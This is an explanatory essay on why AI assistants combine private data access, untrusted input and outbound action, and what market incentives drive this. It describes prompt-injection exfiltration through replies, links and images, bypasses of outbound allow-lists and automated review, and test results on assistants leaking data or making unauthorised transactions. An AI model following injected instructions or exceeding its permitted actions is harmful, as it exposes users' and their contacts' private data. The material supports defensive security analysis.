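# Market incentives for AI assistants that combine private data access with outbound action

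## The three capabilities and the risk of combining them

An AI assistant is a program, built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for a person, such as summarising mail, booking travel or paying bills. Three abilities make it useful. Private access is the ability to read data its user keeps from others, such as email, files, health records and bank accounts. Open input is exposure to text or images that an outsider can create, such as web pages and incoming email. Outbound action is anything the assistant does that reaches beyond the user's own data, such as sending an email, making a payment or even loading a web address. A product that gives one assistant all three is a full bundle.

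Many ordinary errands require all three capabilities. To rebook a cancelled flight, an assistant has to read the airline's message, look up the traveller's calendar and card details, and use the airline's website. But the same combination lets a stranger who can get text in front of the assistant use it to steal from the person it works for. Security specialists have therefore urged sellers to remove or narrow one of the three capabilities, or to put a fixed check in front of it. Sellers have commercial reasons to offer all three anyway. How much weight the specialists' advice deserves depends on how the attack works and how much each defence reduces the assistant's usefulness.

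### Prompt injection

A language model reads all its input as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. That sequence includes the maker's standing instructions, the user's request and the text of any web page the assistant has opened. People can direct the model in plain language because it follows instructions it finds in text, but it cannot reliably tell whose instructions they are. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this weakness by putting instructions in text the assistant will read, so that the assistant follows them.

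In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) explains that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, a database attack that also works by mixing trusted commands with untrusted data. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, but a language model receives both through the same channel. Willison also distinguishes prompt injection from jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to produce something its maker forbids. He argues that developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as an embarrassment for the vendor, even though the user loses data.

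The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, calls an attack direct when the user types the hostile text and indirect when the assistant retrieves it from a web page, document or email. Indirect attacks are the concern for an assistant with all three capabilities, because the attacker doesn't need access to the user's account and only has to put text where the assistant will read it.

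Researchers have demonstrated such attacks against many commercial products. Willison's list of cases starts with ChatGPT in April 2023 and later includes Google Bard, Slack and xAI's Grok. The most recent cases, from the weeks before he wrote in June 2025, involved Microsoft 365 Copilot and tools from GitHub and GitLab. Vendors fixed almost all of these promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left. The list is good evidence that the flaw was common in shipped products, but because it consists of researchers' reports, it doesn't show how often criminals were using the flaw.

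### Removing one ability at a time

Suppose an assistant can read its user's mail, open links and send replies. A stranger sends the user a message with instructions for the assistant buried in it. When the user asks for a summary of new mail, the assistant reads the message, follows the instructions, looks up something private elsewhere in the inbox, and passes it on. It can send the private text in a reply, or write it into a web address and open that link, since whoever runs the site can see each address a visitor requests. Security writers call this exfiltration, the moving of private data to someone who should not have it. The user may see only an ordinary summary.

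Without access to private data, the assistant still reads the stranger's message, but the theft fails because the assistant has nothing worth sending. It also cannot do most of its job. If it cannot see the inbox, it cannot find last month's invoice or tell whether a message belongs to an earlier conversation.

A designer could instead restrict open input by letting the assistant read mail only from senders the user trusts. The hostile message then never reaches the model. However, the user loses help with the mail that most needs sorting, such as enquiries from new customers or a first letter from a landlord. Some risk also remains, because an attacker may have taken over a trusted sender's account.

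If the designer removes outbound action, the assistant may still read the hostile message and even follow it, but it cannot send the private text anywhere. The assistant can still search, summarise and draft, but the user has to press send and look up anything on the live web without its help. Willison regards outbound action as by far the easiest of the three abilities to restrict without making the product much less useful. The restriction works only if the designer closes every outbound route. An assistant that cannot send mail can leak just as much if it still opens links or displays images from outside addresses.

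### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison calls the combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally in a way that could send the data out. He advised users as well as developers to avoid the combination entirely. Users can combine all three capabilities themselves through connectors, which are ready-made links between an assistant and outside services. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such links, encourages users to mix connectors from different makers, and no single vendor can then take responsibility for the whole combination. One connector may also be enough. GitHub's could read public bug reports that anybody can file, read private code, and publish changes where an outsider could see them.

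Four months later, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which credits Willison and a similar policy for the Chromium browser, turned the idea into a design rule. It lists three properties an agent can have: it can process untrustworthy inputs, have access to sensitive systems or private data, and "change state or communicate externally". Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these within one session until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. An agent that needs all three should run only under supervision, with either a person's approval or some other reliable check.

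Willison's third element is a channel for stealing data, while Meta's also covers any change the agent can make, whether or not information leaves. Suppose an assistant can delete files or pay a bill to a company already on the user's list, but cannot contact a stranger. A hostile message could still make it wipe a folder or pay the same bill five times. Meta's test covers this assistant, but Willison's does not. Outbound action, as defined above, falls between the two because it includes payments but not deletion of the user's own files.

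Meta applies the rule to three example products. A travel assistant searches the open web and holds the user's personal details, so Meta would require a person to confirm every booking or deposit and would bar the assistant from visiting web addresses it composed. A research assistant that browses freely and fills in forms runs in an isolated browser without the user's logins. An internal coding agent with access to live company systems reads only material from authors the company trusts. An agent may also switch capabilities during a session, for instance by browsing first and then permanently disabling communication before it opens internal files.

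The travel assistant reads strangers' text, knows private details and makes purchases, but Meta counts it as having only two of the three properties because the third is subject to a check. A seller can therefore follow the Rule of Two and still advertise all three abilities, but the protection then depends on how well the check works. Meta concedes that a user may blindly confirm a warning. It also says that the rule does not address spam or an agent's own mistakes, and that some sought-after uses, such as background processes, will not fit it easily.

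### Forms of restraint

Makers and security specialists have settled on a fairly small set of measures.

| Form of restraint | How it works | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | The assistant can read mail or files but cannot send, edit or delete | Replies, filing and bookings |
| Logged-out browsing | The assistant visits websites without the user's passwords | Tasks inside the user's accounts |
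| Cached web pages | The assistant reads stored copies, so no request reaches the live site | Current prices, new pages, online forms |
| Outbound allow-list | The assistant can contact only the addresses or recipients on a fixed list | New correspondents and unlisted sites |
| Approval prompts | The assistant asks the user to allow an action before taking it | Time, attention and unattended work |
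| Separate assistants for separate jobs | One assistant browses the web and another reads the mail, and neither has all three abilities | Errands that join the two |

None of these safeguards is complete. Read-only access protects the inbox from tampering but does little against theft if the assistant can also open links. OpenAI's optional Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT uses cached pages, which may still contain hostile text that distorts an answer. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies, points out that approving or refusing a message at a prompt does not undo the assistant's reading of sensitive records or prevent disclosure by another permitted path.

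Most of these measures are what the Frontier Model Forum calls deterministic controls. They work outside the model, so a network filter, for example, blocks an unlisted address no matter what the model has read. Probabilistic controls, such as a classifier trained to recognise attacks, make attacks less likely to succeed but cannot guarantee protection. A research design called CaMeL is meant to provide firm guarantees while giving up fewer features. It turns the user's request into restricted program code and tracks where every piece of data came from, so that a stranger's text cannot silently become a command. The Forum recommends deterministic limits but acknowledges that they may not balance security and usefulness well on their own.

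Fixed limits can also have gaps, and Willison has collected several examples. Claude's tool for opening web pages accepted only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, with an exception for links on pages it had already opened. The researcher Ayush Paul used that exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer, and Anthropic, Claude's maker, then removed the exception. The outbound allow-list of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, included Anthropic's own service, and the security firm PromptArmor showed that an attacker could receive files there. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user's own inbox without approval, and images in those emails could leak data when the user opened the messages. In each case the rule worked as written, but its designers had overlooked a way for data to get out. Engineers can find and close such gaps, but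 it is harder to stop a model from occasionally following malicious instructions.

### Whether better defences make restraint unnecessary

The main objection to restraint is that models have become so much harder to fool that giving up features no longer makes sense. This objection has considerable support, since results from the summer look very different from earlier ones. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that single attacks on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards, and that even with safeguards, attackers had broken through in 57.1% of cases by the 200th attempt.

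Anthropic commissioned the most striking of these tests from the testing company Trajectory Labs, which used the versions of two coding assistants, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, available on 17 July 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the testers wrote 72 indirect injection scenarios, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each ten times. An attempt counted as successful if it caused harm such as data theft, fraud or the phishing of passwords. Claude ran in auto mode, in which one automated check scans incoming material for hostile instructions and another reviews each action before it happens. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's comparable automatic review switched on. With the checks off, the rates were 19.03% for Sol and an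 average of 0.09% for the Claude models, so most of Claude's resistance came from the models themselves.

OpenAI's own figures for the same generation are similar. It published the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) in July and added prompt-injection results in August. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), about 0.05% of direct attacks on Sol succeeded, while indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against the cheaper Terra and 2.94% against Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, reports that the next model resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, up from 96.23% for Sol, which makes its failure rate about one-eighteenth of Sol's. OpenAI has since published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November.

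The 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If all the attempts were independent, zero successes would put the true success rate below roughly 0.4% with 95% confidence (a common shortcut is to divide three by the number of attempts). If runs of the same scenario tend to come out alike, dividing by 72 is safer, which raises the upper limit to about 4%. Both limits apply only to the kinds of attack tested. Trajectory Labs had tuned its attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a real attacker can tune against the current one. The test also covered coding assistants with a browser link that Trajectory Labs built itself, so it left out the safeguards in both makers' own browser products. OpenAI had released a newer automatic review by the time Anthropic published.

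An attack's chance of success depends heavily on the attacker, and also on the number of attempts. OpenAI found that GPT-Red, a model it trained to invent attacks, broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. On a set of 1,810 attacks from the security company Gray Swan, OpenAI estimates that an attacker with 15 tries per scenario would succeed against Astra 8.5% of the time and against Sol 27.0% of the time. In a Gray Swan test reported by The Decoder, the rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5, though Opus 5 let nothing through in 129 browser scenarios. These rates are low by the standards of early 2026, but they are still uncomfortable for a product that reads mail, because messages cost almost nothing to send. At Astra's average failure rate of 0.21%, an attack on 10,000 assistants would succeed about 21 times.

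Willison (2026) would love to believe the Trajectory Labs result but wants more independent confirmation. He accepts that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every step. However, he notes that it let through 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment on human approval, and he doubts that any such check could catch a malicious software package that looks routine. He would rather find ways to run agents without the data or tools that could do harm. Later that month, the researcher Johann Rehberger got past auto mode by a route that Willison agreed was not classic prompt injection. Rehberger's reported success rate of 60 to 80% should not be compared with Anthropic's zero because it rests on batches of five runs, as Crosley observes in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

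Limits also guard against mistakes the assistant makes without any attacker involved. OpenAI tested Astra on deliberately tricky office tasks, with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, under the default confirmation policy. Astra disclosed data it should not have in 4.5% of the disclosure tests and made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of the transaction tests. Even a perfect detector of hostile text would not prevent these errors, but an allow-list or a spending limit contains them whatever their cause.

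The objection is partly right. Better models have weakened the case for severely restricting an everyday assistant to stop a rare attack, but there is still a case for fixed limits where a single failure would be serious or irreversible. The makers give similar advice. In its guide, OpenAI tells companies to limit what an agent can reach and calls instructions alone "a weak defense", and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In its products, however, Anthropic has begun to replace user approval of each action with automated defence. On 22 October 2026 it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

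## Economic theory of why sellers combine them

Better defences give sellers one reason to keep all three abilities in a single assistant, but economic theory suggests many would do so even with poor defences. The abilities are worth more together than apart, and buyers have trouble judging how secure a product is. Some of the harm falls on people who neither bought nor sold the assistant. In a young market, early customers can also be worth more to a seller than early security. The main deterrent is the fear of losing customers after an incident.

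### Complementarity

Two goods are complements when owning one makes the other more valuable, as with a printer and ink. Suppose the errands a person gives an assistant are worth 100 a year, and 40 of this comes from errands that need all three abilities, such as rebooking a cancelled flight. Adding the missing ability to an assistant that has any two makes it worth at least 40 a year more to the buyer, who gains all of those errands plus any simpler ones that use the new ability. This gives the seller a strong reason to add it.

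In *The Coasean Singularity*, an economics chapter on markets with AI agents, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues expect people to want software agents, like human ones, to be able to act, know their client's preferences, and be loyal. How much the agent has to know depends on the job. An assistant needs far more private information to find a house than to sell one, because a seller mostly cares about price and speed, while a buyer may care about commuting time, schools, layout and much else. Shahidi and colleagues also expect agents to take on work that people would never have attempted themselves, because software can keep trying, or keep watching a market, for months at little cost. Requiring approval at every step removes much of that benefit, because the user then has to keep watching too.

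Sellers are unsure what people will pay for assistants. Copies of software cost almost nothing to make, so sellers may fund assistants through advertising, bundle them with phones or deliveries, or offer a limited free version beside a full paid one. A seller may limit the free version mainly to make the full bundle look worth paying for. *Why Information Security is Hard* (Ross Anderson, 2001) quotes an 1849 account of a similar practice on French railways, which left third-class carriages without roofs so that passengers who could afford second class would pay for it.

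The figure of 40 depends on how the seller restricts the product. An outbound allow-list that permits mail to the user's regular correspondents would still let the assistant do many of the errands that need all three abilities. Complementarity is therefore a much stronger argument against removing an ability than against narrowing it.

### Information asymmetry

A buyer can try an assistant's features in an afternoon, but its resistance to attack is harder to judge, and the seller usually knows more about it. Economists call this information asymmetry, and their standard example is the used-car market.

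In Anderson's simple version, a market contains 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which is which, so buyers expect an even chance of a good car and offer $2,000. Owners of good cars refuse to sell at that price, buyers notice that only lemons are on offer, and the price drops to $1,000.

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) describes cars whose quality, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 2. A car is worth x to its owner and 1.5x to a buyer, so every car ought to be sold. But at any price p, only owners whose cars are worth p or less will sell. The average quality on offer is then p/2, which is worth 0.75p to a buyer, so nobody buys at any price.

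A company that spends money on making its full bundle safer can be in the same position as the owner of a good used car in Akerlof's market for lemons. If buyers cannot tell its assistant from a careless rival's, they will not pay extra for it. Akerlof points out that when buyers judge by the average, most of the reward for good quality goes to sellers as a group, so each seller has a reason to leave improving quality to the others.

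The argument needs some adjustment for restraint. Buyers can see that an assistant has no send button, so a seller cannot easily pass off a full bundle as a restrained product. But buyers cannot see how much harm the missing button prevents. They notice everything the restrained product can't do and only part of the harm it prevents, which puts it at a disadvantage even when its maker is completely honest.

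Critics have also questioned whether sellers know much more than buyers. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), a blog post, proposes a "Market for Silver Bullets" in which both sides are equally ill-informed. It cites a Forrester survey, commissioned by Microsoft and the security company RSA, in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. As the post concedes, the survey doesn't settle the matter, because it covered companies that use security controls and reveals little about what the makers know.

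Both views have some support in the case of AI. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that developers know what safety problems arose during development and how their models did in internal tests, and that much of this stays private. It also says that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a system will behave in use. A maker with a million users will see incidents that no single buyer could, but it may still be guessing about next year's attacks. Making sellers publish what they know would help buyers learn about known problems, but predicting how systems will behave in use requires better measurement.

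### Externalities

An externality is a cost that falls on people who are neither the buyer nor the seller. Anderson borrows an example from the economist Hal Varian, in which computer owners might happily spend $100 on anti-virus software to protect themselves but would hardly spend $1 to stop criminals from using their machines to attack Amazon or Microsoft. According to *Information Security Economics*, Camp and Wolfram compared insecure computers to air pollution in 2000 and proposed tradable credits for vulnerabilities, like carbon credits.

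With assistants, the user's contacts are the people most obviously exposed. A friend who emailed the user a medical result or a client who emailed a contract has no say in which assistant reads it. An attacker who controls the assistant may also write to those contacts in the user's name. Employers face a similar problem when a worker connects an assistant to a company account, because the worker saves time while the company bears most of the loss if its files leak.

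Assistants can burden strangers even without an attack. Shahidi and colleagues mention websites that pay for a growing volume of automated visits, and employers who sort through large numbers of AI-written job applications. The web-infrastructure company Cloudflare now lets site owners charge automated visitors for access, so whoever sends the visitor bears some of the cost. There is no equally simple way to charge for the risk that an assistant will leak a letter.

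Bengio and colleagues treat harm to third parties as a market failure, arguing that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread thinly, arrives late or is hard to trace. Harm from inbox theft can be all three, since a criminal may use the stolen data months later and the victim may never learn which assistant leaked it. Their argument concerns AI in general, so it supports the direction of the incentive but doesn't indicate its size. Anderson offers some historical evidence that the incentive matters. In disputes over cash machines, US banks had to prove the customer wrong, while in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands the customer had to prove the bank wrong. US banks spent less on security than banks in those countries but suffered much less fraud.

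*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) describes a broader problem, the "Trojan Horse" externality, in which AI agents' work passes the available tests without doing what people wanted. The paper calculates its size as (1 − τ)(1 − s)L, where L is the amount of work agents do, s is the share of it that people can afford to check, and τ measures how closely agents follow human intent, from 0 to 1. To take invented figures, if agents do 1,000 tasks, people can afford to check 60% of them and τ is 0.95, then 0.05 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 20 bad tasks go uncaught. If the number of tasks doubles and the share people can afford to check falls to 40%, the number of uncaught bad tasks triples to 60.

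Catalini and colleagues call this risk unpriced. Whoever deploys the agents gets the savings at once, while much of the cost arrives later and falls on others. A hijacked assistant that returns an ordinary summary while copying the inbox fits this description, although their own examples involve no attacker. They include code that passes every test but contains a hidden vulnerability, and a teaching program that pleases students by giving them the answers.

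They also warn that companies will be tempted to use AI to check AI, and that similar models may miss the same things. The Trajectory Labs tests described earlier partly support this worry, since automatic review caught most of the attacks that GPT-5.6 Sol missed but let nearly a third through. The formula is still a theoretical sketch because nobody has measured s or τ for a real assistant.

### A worked example

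In an illustrative case, a full bundle is worth 100 a year to its buyer and causes expected harm of 60, while a restrained product is worth 60 and causes no harm. The net benefit to society is 40 from the bundle and 60 from the restrained product, so society does better with the restrained product.

The buyer may take into account only a share f of the harm. The buyer then values the bundle at 100 − 60f and picks it if 100 − 60f > 60, which happens when f is below two thirds.

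| Share of harm the buyer counts | How much the bundle seems worth | How much the restrained product seems worth | Buyer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 60 | Bundle |
| One quarter | 85 | 60 | Bundle |
| One half | 70 | 60 | Bundle |
| Two thirds | 60 | 60 | Either |
| All | 40 | 60 | Restrained product |

A buyer might count only half the harm because the other half falls on contacts and employers, or because they underestimate their own risk by half. If both are true, f, the fraction of the harm the buyer counts, is one quarter. Better information can correct the underestimate, but it cannot raise f above one half as long as the buyer cares only about their own losses, and at one half they would still choose the bundle.

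Better information for buyers helps sell good defences more than it helps sell restraint. A third product could be a full bundle with better defences, which costs 10 more to make and reduces the expected harm from 60 to 20. Its net value to society is 100 − 20 − 10 = 70, the highest of the three. A buyer who counts half the harm gains 20 from the better defences and would pay the extra 10. The sale fails only if the buyer can't tell the safer bundle from the ordinary one. A trustworthy test could therefore create a market for safer bundles while leaving restrained products unsold.

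Buyers also differ. Someone who rarely needs all three abilities at once might value the restrained product at 90, and would choose it if they took into account more than a sixth of the harm. A restrained product can therefore survive in a niche even if most buyers reject it.

The conclusion depends on the figure of 60 for expected harm. If expected harm is below 40, the full bundle is the better product overall, even counting third parties' losses, though they still bear those losses unless somebody compensates them. Recent progress could easily bring harm below 40. If harm fell as steeply as the rate of successful indirect attacks did between Sol and GPT-6 Astra, 60 would become a little over 3, and insisting on restraint would waste much of the product's value. Harm may not fall that far, because attackers can send more messages and users may trust a better assistant with more valuable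 accounts.

### Races for users and developers

Anderson lists three features of information technology markets that reward speed. A product is often worth more to each user when more people use it. The first copy of a program may cost millions while later copies cost almost nothing, so competition on price alone pushes prices towards zero. Customers also find it expensive to switch products. Such markets tend to end up with one dominant firm, and Anderson regards "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" as perfectly rational for a company trying to become that firm.

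Anderson cites a standard result in network economics that a customer base is worth its members' total cost of switching to a competitor. In another invented example, an early launch wins a million users who would each lose 50 by leaving, because they would have to reconnect their accounts and teach a new assistant their preferences. Those users are worth 50 million to the seller. If flaws in the early product cause 80 million in harm and the seller pays for a quarter of it, the seller still comes out 30 million ahead, while other people bear 60 million in losses. A seller might therefore launch early even if it knew exactly how much damage would follow.

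Sellers also compete for outside developers, whose work makes the sellers' products more useful. Anderson argues that Microsoft shipped Windows 95 and 98 with little security because compulsory protections would have made application developers' work harder. Connectors are the equivalent for assistants, and a strict allow-list or demanding review makes each one more work to build. A seller that skips these controls may get more connectors, which attract more users, who in turn attract more connectors.

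Some features of the assistant market weaken this effect. The Model Context Protocol lets one connector work with assistants from different makers, so a developer does not have to choose which assistant to support. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish assistants that a platform provides, which tend to lock users in, from assistants that users bring with them, which carry their preferences from site to site. If the second kind prevails, early scale will be worth less.

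Bengio and colleagues describe the same pressure among AI developers generally, where a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious one. "Get it right by version 3" may also work better for some fixes than for others. A seller can make its model more resistant to attack without users noticing any loss, but removing an ability is much harder once people have built routines around it. The choice of abilities at launch may therefore be difficult to reverse.

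### Competition and safety spending

Competition can also push safety spending up. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Nikita Tsoy, 2026) mathematically models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. The provider first chooses how much to spend on making the language model safer. The firms then bargain with it over access fees, choose how much safety training of their own to add, and finally choose how much to sell. The provider and the firms all try to maximise profit and anticipate the later steps.

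In Tsoy's model, a firm's cost per unit sold is a + b/N^β. N is the total amount of safety training behind the firm's product, a is the cost that would remain after perfect training, b is the extra cost of accidents at the starting level of training, and β measures how quickly more training reduces accidents. The provider's training helps every firm, but it suits each firm's task less well than the firm's own training does.

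Tsoy finds that competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the profits of the industry as a whole. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, so it gains more than the industry does. For five firms with moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β set at 1, the formulas give a level of safety training about 1.5 times the one that would maximise industry profit. This is still about 3% below the level that maximises what Tsoy calls market welfare, which counts profits and consumers' benefits but not direct harm to consumers. With eight or more such firms, safety training would exceed that level too.

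The provider, by contrast, may spend too little. Its safety work benefits all the firms, but the provider collects only part of the value in each negotiation. Suppose the provider has half the bargaining power, charges a subscription, and works in a market where the firms also do some training themselves. If its training transfers to their tasks with an exponent of 0.5, it invests roughly a quarter of the amount best for the industry. The firms would pay for more if they acted together, but they bargain one at a time. Stronger competition can also reduce total safety spending by lowering the profits that make it worthwhile.

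Tsoy assumes that safety spending never makes the product less useful. This is reasonable for the kind of safety in the model, where a company collects more training data so that its chatbot gives bad legal advice less often. The assumption fails when safety means removing an ability. In the worked example, a seller that moves from the full bundle to the restrained product gives up 40 in value, and buyers who ignore the harm will go to a rival that still sells the full bundle. Competition would then discourage sellers from removing abilities, even though it encourages them to improve training.

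Together, the two cases imply that competition could produce assistants that resist attack better every year while keeping all their abilities. The product changes and test results that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 roughly fit this pattern, but they do not prove that competition caused it.

The model differs from the assistant market in other ways. OpenAI and Anthropic sell assistants directly to the public as well as renting their models to other firms, so they don't have to share the benefit of safety work on their own products. In the main version, only the downstream firms pay for accidents, and Tsoy sets catastrophic risks aside. An extension adds harm to consumers, but its results are mixed because safer products cause less harm per sale but also sell more. In 2002, Gordon and Loeb used the same mathematical form as the model's accident curve for the risk of security breaches.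 But the risk from an attacker who studies a defence and adapts to it may not follow any smooth curve.

### Reputation and repeat purchase

Akerlof thought some markets with hidden quality could avoid collapse. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller. With a brand name, buyers know what to expect and can retaliate by buying less in future if they are disappointed. Akerlof's example is the restaurant chain beside an American highway, where travellers who know nothing about the town can rely on the name. Makers of assistants similarly depend on repeat business. Many sell monthly subscriptions, and the large ones have other products under the same brand.

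Whether this is enough depends on how much more the bundle earns and how much future profit it puts at risk. In the worked example, a buyer who counts a quarter of the harm would pay up to 25 a year more for the bundle than for the restrained product. If a customer is worth 200 in future profit, the seller does better with restraint only when the bundle adds more than a one-in-eight chance each year of losing that customer. Isolated thefts that few people hear about would add far less risk than that, though a public scandal might add enough.

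Customers can punish a seller only if they notice the harm and trace it to the assistant, and victims of prompt injection may be unable to do so. Serious incidents may also be too rare for people to learn from. If each user had a one-in-a-thousand chance of an incident every year, about 99 in 100 would go ten years without one and might reasonably conclude that the product was safe.

Researchers make up for some of this by demonstrating attacks in public before criminals use them. Companies fixed the flaws on Willison's list quickly, which suggests that concern for their reputation can speed up repairs. But the fixes usually left the underlying ability in place, so there is little sign that this concern leads companies to limit what their assistants can do.

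Catalini and colleagues offer a more hopeful forecast for business customers. They argue that as AI makes software cheap to write, any platform will be able to generate thousands of connectors, so having more than a rival will no longer protect a seller. AI will also do much of the work of moving a company's data from one supplier to another. Businesses will then pay for connectors that somebody has reviewed for security, keeps up to date and accepts responsibility for. A seller with extensive records of past disputes and fraud cases would have a further advantage, since it could recognise new problems faster than a newcomer.

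If they are right, sellers could start to compete on trust instead of scale. They could still sell the full bundle, because a customer may pay for a carefully checked connector and keep using all three abilities. Competing on trust also favours companies that people already know. Akerlof warned that the institutions that make up for hidden quality tend to concentrate power, and a small company with a safer assistant may struggle to convince customers that it is safer.

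### Predictions that evidence can test

The popularity of full bundles is not enough to tell whether they are a good product or a market failure. Buyers would choose them if the harm had become small, but also if it were serious and they ignored it. Better evidence comes from how buyers and sellers respond to changes in information, competition or who bears the loss.

| Explanation | What should happen if it is right | What would count against it |
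|---|---|---|
| Complementarity | People reject restrained products mainly because of errands that need all three abilities | People who often have such errands keep using restrained products |
| Information asymmetry | Trusted test results change what people buy or how much they pay | Buyers understand the results and ignore them |
| Externalities | Informed buyers choose restraint more often when they bear the loss themselves | Their choices stay the same whoever bears the loss |
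| Race for scale | Sellers launch with broad access and add limits later, especially when rivals are close | Sellers in close races launch with tight limits |
| Competition in safety spending | Closer competition brings better resistance to attack | Resistance stops improving as competition grows |
| Reputation | Customers leave after well-known incidents, and sellers narrow what their assistants can do | Use keeps growing, and sellers repair only the flaw in question |

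Several of these explanations can be right at once, and some imply that different buyers will choose differently. A company that would have to pay for a leak of its own files bears more of the harm than a person whose inbox mostly exposes other people, so companies should be more willing than consumers to buy assistants that limit the combination. If both groups choose full bundles equally often, either the harm is smaller than security specialists fear or companies are no better than consumers at judging it. An estimate of actual losses per user would help show which is true.

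## What assistant makers launched and how they sold it

Product launches give a first test of two of these explanations, complementarity and the race for scale. OpenAI released five such products between 2023 and 2026, so comparing them can show changes over time without mixing in differences between companies.

### From plugins to Dots

OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) introduced the company's first links between ChatGPT and outside services. The company's own web browser could retrieve pages but not submit forms, and its code tool had no internet access. OpenAI's testers had already found that plugins without safeguards could enable prompt injection and fraudulent email.

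OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) presented an agent that used websites as a person does, by clicking, typing and scrolling. It needed no special integration with a site, and it could submit forms, which the 2023 browser could not. Six months later, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) presented an agent that could also connect to services such as Gmail. OpenAI conceded that the broader tools and larger audience raised the overall risk, and it advised users to disable any connector a task didn't need.

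In October 2025 OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with the agent built in, and in January 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Cowork. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work in July 2026 with *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026). At the same time, it began to retire Atlas and put a browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app instead. Meta launched Muse, a free personal assistant, on 8 September. OpenAI launched Dots three weeks later and advertised them in *Introducing dots* as "always-on agents built to handle everything".

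| OpenAI product | Private data it can read | Outside text it takes in | What it can do outward | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugins, March 2023 | Uploaded files and whatever a chosen plugin supplies | Web pages, plugin results | Load pages, take limited actions through plugins | User picks the plugins; browser cannot submit forms |
| Operator, January 2025 | Accounts on websites where the user logs in | Web pages, and mail if the user opens it there | Fill in forms, place orders, send email | User enters passwords and card details, approves orders and emails, and watches on email and finance sites |
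| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | The same, plus connected mail, calendars and files | Web pages, incoming mail | The same, plus running code with limited network access | User logs in, approves purchases and watches while it sends email |
| ChatGPT Work, July 2026 | Connected mail, chat and files, plus files on the user's computer | Web pages, incoming messages | Act in the browser and in desktop apps, send reports | User decides when it must ask; another model reviews important actions |
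| Dots, September to December 2026 | Connected apps, ChatGPT's memory, accounts it signs in to | Web pages, mail, documents | Sign in, make bookings and purchases, request refunds | User approves logins, payments and bookings, and makes money transfers personally |

Operator already combined private data access with outbound action whenever its user logged in to an email account, although the user had to watch it work there. ChatGPT agent took less effort, since a connector could search the inbox without anyone opening it in the browser.

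OpenAI said it merged Operator and deep research in 2025 because many of the requests people made to Operator were better suited to deep research, a separate tool that gathered and analysed information but could not operate websites. It kept deep research available as an option, but its main response was to build a single agent that did both jobs rather than steer those people towards the narrower tool. People no longer had to choose the right tool, but someone who only wanted a report was now using an assistant that could also place orders.

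### Whether the checks loosened

Signing in and paying now take users much less effort. Operator handed control to the user for every login and for card details. Since 2 December 2026, a dot has been able to use a saved login once its owner approves, according to *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), a guide from the security site Xcelcor. On the same day, US subscribers to the $20 plan gained Wallet, which completes purchases inside ChatGPT after the user approves them, according to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026).

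Once a user approves a login, the dot stays signed in until the session expires. ChatGPT agent already kept its cookies, the small files that keep a browser logged in, for as long as each website allowed. The change does not expose more passwords. OpenAI says that the model does not see a login supplied through the password manager 1Password, and Operator did not record what users typed when they took over. But hiding the password does little to protect an account that is already open, because a hijacked assistant can act there without it.

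Supervision has loosened further. A dot works on its own computer in OpenAI's data centres, and Notebookcheck quotes OpenAI as saying that it continues after users close their computers or turn off their phones. Users therefore can't watch it the way Operator's users had to on email sites. A new activity view lets the owner follow, stop or redirect background work and review it afterwards, but an owner who finds a mistaken email in that review cannot recall it.

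OpenAI has also given its assistants more access to memory. It launched ChatGPT agent with memory disabled, but a dot starts with what ChatGPT already remembers about its owner, according to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*. Xcelcor quotes OpenAI as saying that users cannot currently view or delete individual dot memories. An attacker who takes over the assistant therefore has more to steal, including facts the owner may have forgotten sharing.

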